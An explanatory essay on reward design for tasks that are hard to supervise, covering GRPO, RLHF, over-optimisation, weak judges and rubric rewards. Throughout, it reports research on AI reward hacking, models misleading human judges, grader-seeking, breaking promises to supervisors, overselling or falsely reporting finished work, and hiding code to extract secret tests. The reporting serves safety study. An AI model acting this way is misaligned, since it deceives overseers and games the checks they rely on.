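# How to reward AI systems on tasks that neither programs nor people can judge reliably

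## Which tasks can neither a program nor a person mark reliably?

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece in an enormous body of existing writing, which gives it knowledge and fluency. They then train it on its own answers to questions. Each answer gets a score for how good it is, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the score the reward and the procedure reinforcement learning.

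A program can mark a piece of code by running tests, and a person can compare two draft replies to a customer and pick the better one. Some tasks can't be marked reliably either way, such as forecasting what a pension reform will do over the next ten years. No program can check the forecast, and people who read it today can judge how well it is argued but not whether it is right.

### How a reward changes a model

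Several algorithms turn rewards into changes in a model. One of the simplest is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, each answer receives a reward, and the algorithm computes an "advantage" for each:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward of answer i, G is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards are spread. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of answers with a negative one. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change. The full formula has two more terms. One caps how much an answer can gain from a single update, and the other penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

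Suppose four answers score 8, 6, 6 and 4. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the advantages are about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the first and less likely to write answers like the last. It neither encourages nor discourages the two middle answers.

Because of the subtraction, only differences within the group matter. A judge who gives every answer two extra points has no effect on training, but one who marks down a particular kind of answer has a large effect. If the answer that scored 4 was actually the best, but lost marks for stating its uncertainty where the others bluffed, the calculation is the same and the model will still write fewer answers like it. If all the answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. According to *RePO* (2025), this happens mostly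 with questions that are far too easy or far too hard.

A reward can also only favour answers that the model already produces now and then. In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO made the model's most common answer among several tries correct more often, but it did not raise the chance that at least one of the tries was correct. This result comes from one small model on two sets of maths problems, but it illustrates how a reward selects among answers the model can already give. Whoever or whatever sets the reward determines which answers are selected.

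### Programs and people as sources of reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes its reward from a verifier, a program that decides whether an output is correct. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is the best-known early demonstration. DeepSeek gave its model maths problems with known answers and programming problems with test cases, sampled 16 answers to each, and had a program compare the final answer with the key or run the code against the tests. DeepSeek did not show the model how to reason, but over 10,400 training steps the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

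Where no verifier exists, developers usually turn to people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs, because comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check the latest sources. The user prefers the second answer.

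People cannot compare every answer that a model writes in training, so developers use their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts what people would prefer. The standard assumption is that the probability of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal rewards, the probability that a person prefers either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises the probability for the higher-reward answer to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Developers fit the reward model to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible, then train the language model to produce answers that get high rewards.

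So in RLHF the reward is two steps away from the thing that matters. The reward model imitates human judgement, and human judgement tracks quality, each with some error. Any score that stands in for true quality in this way is a proxy reward, and a model that trains against one for too long ends up raising the score without raising the quality, which researchers call over-optimisation. DeepSeek ran into this. In the last stage of training R1 it used a preference-based reward for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer runs led to reward hacking, meaning high scores earned in ways the designers did not intend. (The comparisons behind its helpfulness reward came from an earlier DeepSeek model, a common economy.)

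Verifiers are proxies too, though usually much tighter ones. A test suite covers the cases that its writer thought of.

### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and tasks that are hard to supervise

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, sorts tasks by two properties. The first is how crisp or fuzzy they are. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear criteria of success, so it can be checked and experts reliably agree. A fuzzy task has criteria that are hard to state, and reasonable experts may disagree. Many tasks fall between the two. The second property, which divides the fuzzy tasks, is how hard they are to supervise. Some are easy to supervise because people recognise a good output even if they cannot explain how. Others are hard to supervise because human judgement of the output is "systematically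 flawed".

| Task | Crisp or fuzzy | Who can mark it reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Write a function that must pass a set of unit tests | Crisp | A program |
| Say whether a photograph contains a bus | Fuzzy | Almost anyone |
| Write a short story | Fuzzy | Readers, with some disagreement |
| Forecast a policy's effects over ten years | Fuzzy | Nobody at the time |
| Say what an experiment implies about a model's honesty | Fuzzy | Nobody, so far |

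Bowkis and colleagues use the example of a bus to show that a fuzzy task need not be difficult. No one can write down exactly what makes a shape in a photograph a bus, but people don't need a definition to recognize one.

The short story causes more confusion because the literature uses overlapping terms for it. Bowkis and colleagues class writing as easy to supervise. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) trains a model to write short stories and calls the task "difficult-to-verify". Both descriptions are right, because no program can verify a story but people can still give a decent signal about its quality. Even that signal leaves some room for doubt, because a reader who judges one story at a time will miss faults that only show across many stories, such as a repeated plot.

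The ten-year forecast can be marked reliably when it falls due, if it is worded precisely enough. But training needs the reward now, and a judge today can assess only the argument. A forecast about a policy also involves a comparison with what would have happened without the policy, which nobody can observe. Jan Leike, who has led research on this problem at OpenAI and Anthropic, used economic policy as an example of something people evaluate badly. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), he asked whether anyone has a good system for working out which policy is good, and answered that he didn't know.

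In the last task on the list, the quantity of interest cannot be measured at all. An experiment shows only how a model behaved in a test, so someone has to judge whether it would behave the same way in real use. Small details of the test can make that judgement wrong. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an automated researcher that saves a test for hidden objectives under the file name "scheming_test.py". The model under test could read the name and behave well for that reason, and a reviewer who looked only at the results would not notice the problem.

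A piece of work can be easy to mark in some respects and hard in others. Unit tests, for example, can reliably check what a function does. But Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider how somebody could tell whether a million lines of very complicated code written by a model follow the user's intentions and are safe to run. Passing tests would answer only part of that question.

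### Costly, contested or wrong

A task is hard to supervise when people are confidently wrong in judging it. Discussions of fuzzy tasks tend to confuse this problem with two other complaints about human judgement, that it costs too much and that people disagree about taste, but neither of those makes a task hard to supervise.

Ye and Benton study the case where an expert judges well but can judge only a few outputs. They train a cheap reward model to imitate the expert, and update it with new expert feedback as training continues. When they used this method to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write stories, it achieved around 80% of the attainable improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert gradings. The "expert" was a stronger AI model, Claude Opus 4.1, whose scores were treated as correct by definition. The result therefore shows that a few gradings from a good judge can be enough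 for much of the improvement, but it doesn't address tasks where the judge is unreliable. If the expert overrated purple prose, the reward model would learn to overrate it too.

Disagreement about taste is a different matter, because when readers disagree about which story is better, there is no hidden fact that they have all missed. Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as noisy, subjective and variable from one person to the next, and treat this as a statistical problem. More data helps with the noise, but where tastes really differ, developers have to decide whose preferences count or train models that adapt to the user.

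*Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) describes cases of confident error as yes-or-no questions that have a true answer, but one that is not available to the people doing the training. One of its examples is whether an AI agent's long series of actions harmed anyone.

Extra judges make this kind of error worse. If 101 people judge a comparison independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, their majority verdict is right about 98% of the time. If the question contains a trap that lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Repeated votes would then almost always give the same wrong verdict, and that agreement would look like excellent data. Burns and colleagues, who ran experiments in which a small model labels data for a large one, make the related point that mistakes that depend on the particular question are much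 harder to correct than mistakes scattered at random.

Even experts can agree on a wrong answer. Bowkis and colleagues cite the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. A reward based on a poll of leading physicists in 1880 would have trained a model to answer that the aether exists, and the experts' agreement would have given no sign of the error. Physicists corrected it because they could test the idea, beginning with Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887, and had decades to do so. Researchers in fields whose hypotheses are harder to test, such as psychology, have been less successful at correcting their errors.

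Readers of the research need to distinguish the three complaints because most published methods for training on fuzzy tasks lower the cost of judgement or deal with differences of taste. Such a method can succeed completely without reducing confident errors. The main exception is scalable oversight, which tries to help people judge what they could not judge unaided.

### Experiments with a hidden answer key

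Confident error is hard to study because when nobody knows the right answer, nobody can tell whether a method has found it. Researchers therefore use stand-in tasks, where they know the right answer but hide it from the person or system that supplies the training signal.

The generation–verification gap is the amount by which a model's ability to pick good outputs exceeds its ability to produce them. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) gives the simplest definition, which is the accuracy of the answer selected from several tries minus the accuracy of a single answer. If a model's single answers are right 40% of the time and its selected answers 55% of the time, the gap is 15 points. Hopes of improving a model without outside judges depend largely on this gap, because a model that can pick out its better answers could train on them.

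The gap appears only in some models and on some tasks. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define it in *Mind the Gap* as the rise in average true quality after a model filters its own answers by its own scores. They drew 128 answers to each of thousands of maths problems. Small models such as Llama-2 7B solved a fair number of the problems but showed no gap with nearly every scoring method. Larger models did show a gap. When measured relative to the room left for improvement, it grew steadily with the computation used for initial training under some scoring methods. Most models gained nothing from filtering their own answers on tasks that involved looking up information.

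The gap between producing an answer and checking one may also be several different gaps. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) separates a factual gap (recognising that Paris is the capital of France is easier than recalling it), a computational gap (checking a solution is often easier than finding it) and an aesthetic gap (people recognise great prose that they could not write). Only the first two can be measured objectively. Even with plain facts, a model can give the right answer and still verify badly. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on an invented fact and then on a changed version of it, the models gave the new answer when asked but still confirmed both the old and new answers as correct.

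Leike has argued that evaluation is easier than generation in many fields, including sport and smartphones, though he grants exceptions such as cryptography. The principle is difficult to test on hard-to-supervise tasks, because measuring the gap in difficulty between evaluation and generation requires knowing the true quality of the work. Every measured gap therefore comes from a task with an answer key.

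Sandwiching is an experimental design that puts a model between two groups of people. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, developed it from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. Non-experts, who could not do the task or check the model's work unaided, try to get reliable results from a model that knows more than they do. Experts take no part until the end, when they grade the results. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting doctors or medical books.

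The design needs supervisors who are weaker than the model. In their own trial, Bowman and colleagues used exam and reading-comprehension questions, with existing answer keys in place of the experts. One participant in each of the two groups of five did better alone than the model's best result, and the researchers excluded both participants. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to software. A non-expert says what a program should do, a model writes the specification, and an expert grades how well it matches what the non-expert wanted.

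Sandwiching produces errors that the participants cannot see but someone else can. It is therefore a good model of a layman supervising a medical AI, but a weaker one of the physicists of 1880, who had no one to ask. Leike argues that once tasks are hard enough, there are no better experts left to hire.

Performance gap recovered (PGR) expresses the result of such an experiment as a single number. Burns and colleagues introduced it for strong models that learn from weak supervisors:

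PGR = (result of the method − weak performance) / (ceiling − weak performance)

Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60, and the strong model scores 80 after training on the true answers. If the strong model reaches 75 with only the weak supervisor's labels, the method has closed 15 points of the 20-point gap, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it does when trained on the true answers.

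A PGR can mislead when the gap is small. With a weak score of 60 and a ceiling of 62, the same 0.75 would represent a gain of 1.5 points, which could easily be noise. A PGR of 0.8 in one paper also may not be equivalent to 0.8 in another, because papers define the scale differently. Burns and colleagues set zero at the weak supervisor's own performance. Ye and Benton set zero at the model's performance before training, and the ceiling at the expert's score when they chose to stop a run that had begun to produce repetitive output. Measuring the ceiling requires true answers, so nobody can compute a PGR for a task that is hard for everyone to supervise.

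### Why the problem presses now

Training improves what the reward measures, and verifiers have made some things very easy to measure. The intermediate versions of R1 show how uneven the improvement can be. A round of reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning raised the score on the mathematics examination from 59% to 74%, but the score on ArenaHard, which tests how well a model's replies to general requests please a judge, fell from 77.0 to 73.2. The ArenaHard score reached 92.3 only after the final stage, which included the preference-based rewards.

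*DeepSeek-R1*, released at the start of 2025, predicts that machines will surpass people at any task a verifier can evaluate, however complex, but calls large-scale reinforcement learning on tasks without a reliable reward an open challenge. As a stopgap for such tasks, DeepSeek trained on examples annotated by people and limited the reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps. Much valuable work is of this kind, including Ye and Benton's examples of diplomacy, moral philosophy and AI safety research.

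As AI progresses, the difficulty of the tasks it can attempt rises, while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate stays roughly the same. Leike drew these as two lines on a graph in his 2023 talk and said RLHF should start to fail around the point where they cross.

Some work already seems close to the point where neither a program nor a person can mark it reliably. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt reports from his own experience that AI systems oversell their work, play down problems and declare unfinished jobs complete, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures from April 2026 on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The developers could catch these cases because any claim of success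 on an impossible task had to be false, but someone judging a ten-year forecast has no such check.

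## What does a model learn from a judge who makes systematic mistakes?

Every judge makes mistakes, but some kinds do far more damage in training than others. Suppose a judge can tell correct answers from wrong ones but enters the opposite verdict at random one time in five. If approval earns a reward of 1 and rejection earns 0, correct answers average 0.8 and wrong answers average 0.2. In a single group of answers, a wrong one may earn more than a correct one. Over thousands of groups, correct answers earn more, so training pushes the model in the same direction as a perfect judge would. It takes longer because the difference in average reward has shrunk from 1 to 0.6.

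Another judge makes no random mistakes but always believes an answer that quotes a statistic, even an invented one. This judge may be wrong much less often than one time in five, but its mistakes all favor answers that quote statistics. Every answer with an invented statistic earns the full reward, so extra data only teaches the model more clearly that inventing statistics is rewarded.

### How training picks up a habit

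Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a general rule for how habits spread. They call anything measurable about an answer a trait, for example whether it quotes a statistic (1 if it does, 0 if it doesn't). In a single training step,

change in the average level of the trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is an answer's score for the trait, and ω is the answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before. Cov is their covariance, which is positive when they tend to be high together. Suppose half of a model's answers quote a statistic, and a step multiplies the probability of each of those answers by 1.1 and of every other answer by 0.9. The covariance is 0.05, so the share of answers with a statistic rises from 50% to 55%. Evolutionary biologists use the same formula, the Price equation, to describe how natural selection changes a population.

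The rule explains the difference between the two judges above, although Soubki and colleagues did not study faulty judges. Random mistakes are unrelated to any trait, so on average they add nothing to the covariance. A bias toward statistics adds to it whenever the model produces some answers with statistics and some without.

Even an error-free reward can teach a bad habit this way. Soubki and colleagues trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint, the answer another person had suggested, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the models followed almost every wrong hint in later tests. Following the hint had earned reward often enough for training to reinforce it. The researchers could detect this because they knew the correct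 answers.

### The same judge on a harder task

A judge who does well on easy tasks can do very badly on hard ones while judging in the same way. Suppose a judge approves every correct answer and every wrong answer with a certain hidden flaw, and rejects the rest. If 30% of a model's answers on one task are correct and 2% have the flaw, the judge approves 32% of the answers, and about 6% of those are wrong. If only 1% of its answers on a harder task are correct and 2% have the flaw, the judge approves 3%, and about 67% of those are wrong.

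Suppose training then raises the probability of every approved answer by the same factor until the model writes nothing else. The judge now approves 100% of the model's answers on both tasks, but only 94% are correct on the easier task and 33% on the harder one. Accuracy on the harder task has still risen from 1% to 33%, so training with a flawed judge can be useful.

But the flaw may well spread faster than that, because a flaw such as an invented statistic can fool the judge on any question, while a correct answer to a hard question has to fit that question. If flawed answers spread ten times as fast as correct ones, 40% of the final answers are wrong on the easier task and 95% on the harder one.

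These numbers are invented, and real judges also reject some correct answers. But the example shows why developers can't measure a judge's error rate on tasks with known answers and assume that it holds elsewhere. If they audited the judge on the easier task, they would find that 6% of approved answers are wrong, and they couldn't infer from this that the figure is 67% on the harder task.

### Over-optimisation and its curves

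The judge in that example only approves or rejects, so an answer that passes can't earn any more reward. With a graded score, a model can keep raising its reward by adding whatever the score overrates, even if the answer gets worse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI with models of the GPT-3 family in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model in place of the human judge and defined its score as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, to imitate its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised language models against the proxies using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest.

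As a measure of how far optimisation had moved a model from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how two models spread their probability over possible texts. It is zero when the models are identical. With d as the square root of this divergence, the true reward followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

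The researchers fitted the constants α and β separately for each method. Roughly, α sets how fast the true reward rises at first and β sets how strongly it bends back down. The proxy reward kept rising approximately in proportion to d, though no simple formula fitted it well.

For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. With the invented constants α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n formula gives a peak true reward of 1.0 when the proxy picks the best of about 150 answers. When the proxy picks the best of 60,000, the true reward is only about 0.66, although the chosen answer has a higher proxy score. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 answers, and it still fitted when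 they tested it on up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the decline was gentler. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A penalty on drifting from the starting model, like the one in GRPO, had much the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the trade-off between drift and true reward.

Gao and colleagues also worked out what random error alone would do. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward X plus independent noise Z. If both follow a normal distribution, the expected gain in true reward is

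gain in proxy reward × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the noise varies as much as the true reward, only half of the apparent gain is real. That is a large loss, but the true reward still rises whenever the proxy does. Since the measured curves turned down, something other than well-behaved noise must have been at work. The researchers mainly suspected patterns that fail outside the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, for example, the proxy will go on favouring length after it has stopped helping.

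*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fit methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's choices as a stand-in for true quality.

These curves are limited evidence about hard-to-supervise tasks because the large reward model standing in for the judge was right by definition. The experiments therefore measured only the errors a proxy makes when it copies a judge. Fresh judgements can correct many of those errors. Gao and colleagues calculate, under simplifying assumptions, that retraining the proxy in k rounds adds βd log k to the final true reward. But if the judge is wrong, the fresh judgements are wrong too, and even a perfect copy of the judge would teach the model the judge's mistakes.

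### When people are the judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training of this kind also fools real people. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem.

For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other on votes from a public website where users pick the better of two chatbot replies. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they watched how people checked programs. Each person wrote roughly two simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests available.

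Thirty-five people recruited online then judged the answers to the questions, with three minutes for each. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run the code. The judges didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and they earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong verdicts, before → after training | Wrong answers approved, before → after training |
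|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models hardly got more answers right. People were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is more often than if they had guessed at random between the two options for each question.

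The trained models defended wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Their programs became harder to read, and wrong programs often passed every test that the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. When Wen and colleagues based the reward on the true answers instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

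The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by other researchers, criticises the set-up of all three of the study's experiments and reports that the result did not replicate in the one setting tested.

The judges had three minutes to read passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which is too little time to read them closely, and they were wrong more than 40% of the time before training began. The reward in the programming experiment came from a small set of simple tests, with no human verdicts. That result shows that people who rely on such tests may not notice when a model has learned to pass them and little else. The models were also small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters. I would not expect the same percentages from an expert with a week to review a forecast, though the expert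 could make the same kind of error.

### Models that side with the grader

Besides particular flaws, a model can learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and supplying it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one trying to do the task, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

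The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, separated the two by giving models false beliefs. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Then they gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared how often each used the first style, f:

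gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when users prefer f

A positive gap means the model favors the grader's preference. The documents had to state opposing preferences for the two because, in early trials that stated only one preference, models inferred that everyone else shared it.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three models, each of which they had trained to please a different target: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right target, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

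They then tested four snapshots from a training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 programming tests, later snapshots sided more with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional EU law. The snapshots differed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The rise was clear in two of the four main tests, but results were mixed in the other two.

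Another experiment made honesty conflict with completing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete the task only by breaking the promise. After reading that the grader rewards task completion and leadership wants honesty, a snapshot from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time. After reading that the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants task completion, it did so 9% of the time. The figures for an early snapshot were 40% and 24%. The late snapshot already broke the promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so the drop to 9% came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty.

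If this tendency is real and general, correcting a judge's known mistakes would help less than it seems. A model that has learned to predict what the judge rewards, rather than just to exploit one mistake, can switch to another mistake when the first is corrected.

The covariance rule suggests why reward-seeking might spread. A trick that works in one training environment earns extra reward only there, while working out what the grader rewards can earn it in every environment. In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, reasoning about reward takes over if the training is varied enough, even when it is rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring how much different training pressures contribute to the spread of a trait. The aim is to find the pressures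 that make bad traits more common, so that developers can change those pressures instead of correcting the traits after they appear.

The evidence is mixed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning with a verifier. The effect did not appear. This was one person's course project, and the two models' training may differ in important ways, but the result is a reason not to assume that all such training produces reward-seeking.

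### Overselling work that is hard to check

Outside controlled experiments, a flawed judge would probably teach a model to make its work look better than it is. Greenblatt, in his April 2026 post for Redwood Research, thinks this is happening. His impression is that AI systems are improving faster at making their work seem good than at doing it well, especially when the work is hard to check.

In one of Greenblatt's examples, a small research project, he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published paper and test some further ideas. It often skipped substantial parts without mentioning this in its report, and it tended to skip the parts where it was most likely to fail visibly. Yet when he asks a model directly whether it completed all the instructions, it typically answers right away that it did not. He tentatively suggests that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded leaving out the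 risky parts and not reporting the omission.

He also found that a second AI reviewer helps only up to a point. Runs in which the AI cheated and overstated its results achieved less but looked better, so the reviewer's rating could be a poor measure of real progress. All this is one researcher's experience with unusually difficult tasks, and he gives no measured rates.

Developers measure how often models try to cheat or falsely report success on impossible tasks. The April 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.7 cover attempted cheating, and those for GPT-5.5 cover false reports of success. These figures come from different companies' tests of different behaviours, so they don't show which model is more honest. They also don't show how often either model misleads people on ordinary work.

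Later models still have this problem. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which METR, an independent testing organisation, detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The model hid code in its trial submissions to extract information about the secret tests. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) write in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that the developers' own reports on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 also describe reward hacking.

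### When visible cheating falls

Some of this behaviour has become less common. Greenblatt found Claude Opus 4.6 significantly better than Opus 4.5 at finishing what it was asked to do. He gave about a 70% chance that the problems he describes would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. But he thought similar problems would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and no program can check the work.

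A better reward can also remove a bad habit. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When they scored each investigation on its own, the model learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. Training worked better when a judge compared two investigations of the same target, and when they included targets with nothing to find, which kept false alarms low. In the successful training, the researchers had planted the bad behaviour themselves, so they knew which targets had it.

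Without such knowledge, a fall in detected cheating is hard to interpret. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 10 are honest solutions, 9 are cheats that a monitor detects, 1 is a cheat that it misses, and the other 80 fail. The developers penalise the detected cheats, and training makes the other 11 successful answers more likely, in equal proportion, until the model writes nothing else. Detected cheating falls from 9% to zero, but actual cheating falls only from 10% to about 9%, because 1 of those 11 answers is an undetected cheat.

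The usual performance score may not reveal the problem either. In some of the controlled tests in *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, the score held steady or improved while a hidden shortcut, such as claiming too often that answers were correct, became more common.

To avoid this, Hu and colleagues propose confining what the model learns from detected cheats to a separate set of parameters and deleting those parameters after training, instead of penalising the cheats. In their experiments, this also prevented cheats that the monitor had missed, presumably because both kinds relied on some of the same learned behaviour. So far they have tried it only on small models with simple monitors.

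## Can an AI judge with written criteria supply the reward?

Most judges make fewer mistakes on narrow questions than on broad ones. It is hard to answer "Is this good medical advice?" consistently, but easy to check whether the advice recommends about 150 units in the first four hours, as long as someone who knows the right dose wrote the question. Rubric rewards rely on this. Someone writes a list of criteria (a rubric), an AI judge checks each output against them, and a formula combines the verdicts into one reward, so no person has to read the thousands of answers a model writes in training.

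### From a list of criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out the basic method. Each prompt has its own k criteria, and criterion j has a weight w_j. The judge sets c_j to 1 if the answer meets the criterion and to 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

r = (w_1c_1 + … + w_kc_k) / (w_1 + … + w_k)

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1. If there is only one criterion and a program checks it, the formula reduces to RLVR.

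One of their medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is to give only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause complications. The table shows how two invented answers score on the rubric for this question, with the weights from the training runs.

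| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | Answer A: full 780 mEq, well presented | Answer B: "150 mEq" and nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the dosing formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | No | No |
| Shows the calculation, then the lower dose | 0.7 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
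| Says that the acidosis is severe | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Avoids giving the full dose without a warning | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 2.0 / 5.3 = 0.38 | 1.9 / 5.3 = 0.36 |

Answer A scores slightly higher, although it recommends five times the right dose. The judge scored every criterion correctly, so the problem comes entirely from the weights. Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that fixed weights can be brittle. In their other version, which performed best overall, the judge reads the whole rubric, weighs the criteria itself, and gives one score from 1 to 10.

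"Rubrics as Rewards" trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions and, in a separate run, on about as many science questions. Stronger models used reference answers to write the rubrics, or marking criteria, and GPT-4o-mini acted as the judge. The main medical test was HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. Rubric training scored up to 31% higher on it, in relative terms, than training on an AI judge's plain scores out of 10. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the advantage was up to 7%. This smaller gain is reassuring because the test is marked with an answer key, so a model can't raise its score by writing answers that merely appeal to a judge.

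A fixed list of generic criteria, such as whether the response is concise and contains correct information, did worse than criteria written for each question.

### Partial credit or one overall verdict

The simplest rubric gives every criterion the same weight, so the reward is the fraction of criteria that the answer meets. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that requires the answer to consist of three bullet points, mention Paris and avoid the word "travel". An answer that meets two of these requirements earns 2/3. A pass-or-fail judge would give it 0, and if every answer in the group failed, the prompt would contribute nothing to training.

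The drawback is that incomplete answers now earn some reward. Dash and colleagues worked out when this trade-off is worthwhile. If the judge's errors on K criteria are independent, the variance of the average verdict is at most 1/(4K). For eight criteria that is 1/32, compared with up to 1/4 for a single yes-or-no verdict. But independence is an optimistic assumption. A judge swayed by a confident tone will probably misjudge several criteria at once, and averaging won't remove a shared error. Extra criteria also don't help if partial credit steers the model towards the wrong thing.

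One experiment tested AI judges with written criteria on instructions whose requirements a program can check, such as length limits and forbidden words. During training, an AI judge supplied the reward using checklists written by another model, DeepSeek-R1, and the program was used only to score the trained model afterwards. Accuracy on IFEval, a standard test of instruction-following, rose from 73.9% to 84.2% with a 20-billion-parameter judge and to 85.0% with a 120-billion-parameter one. When the program supplied the reward instead, accuracy reached 88.9%.

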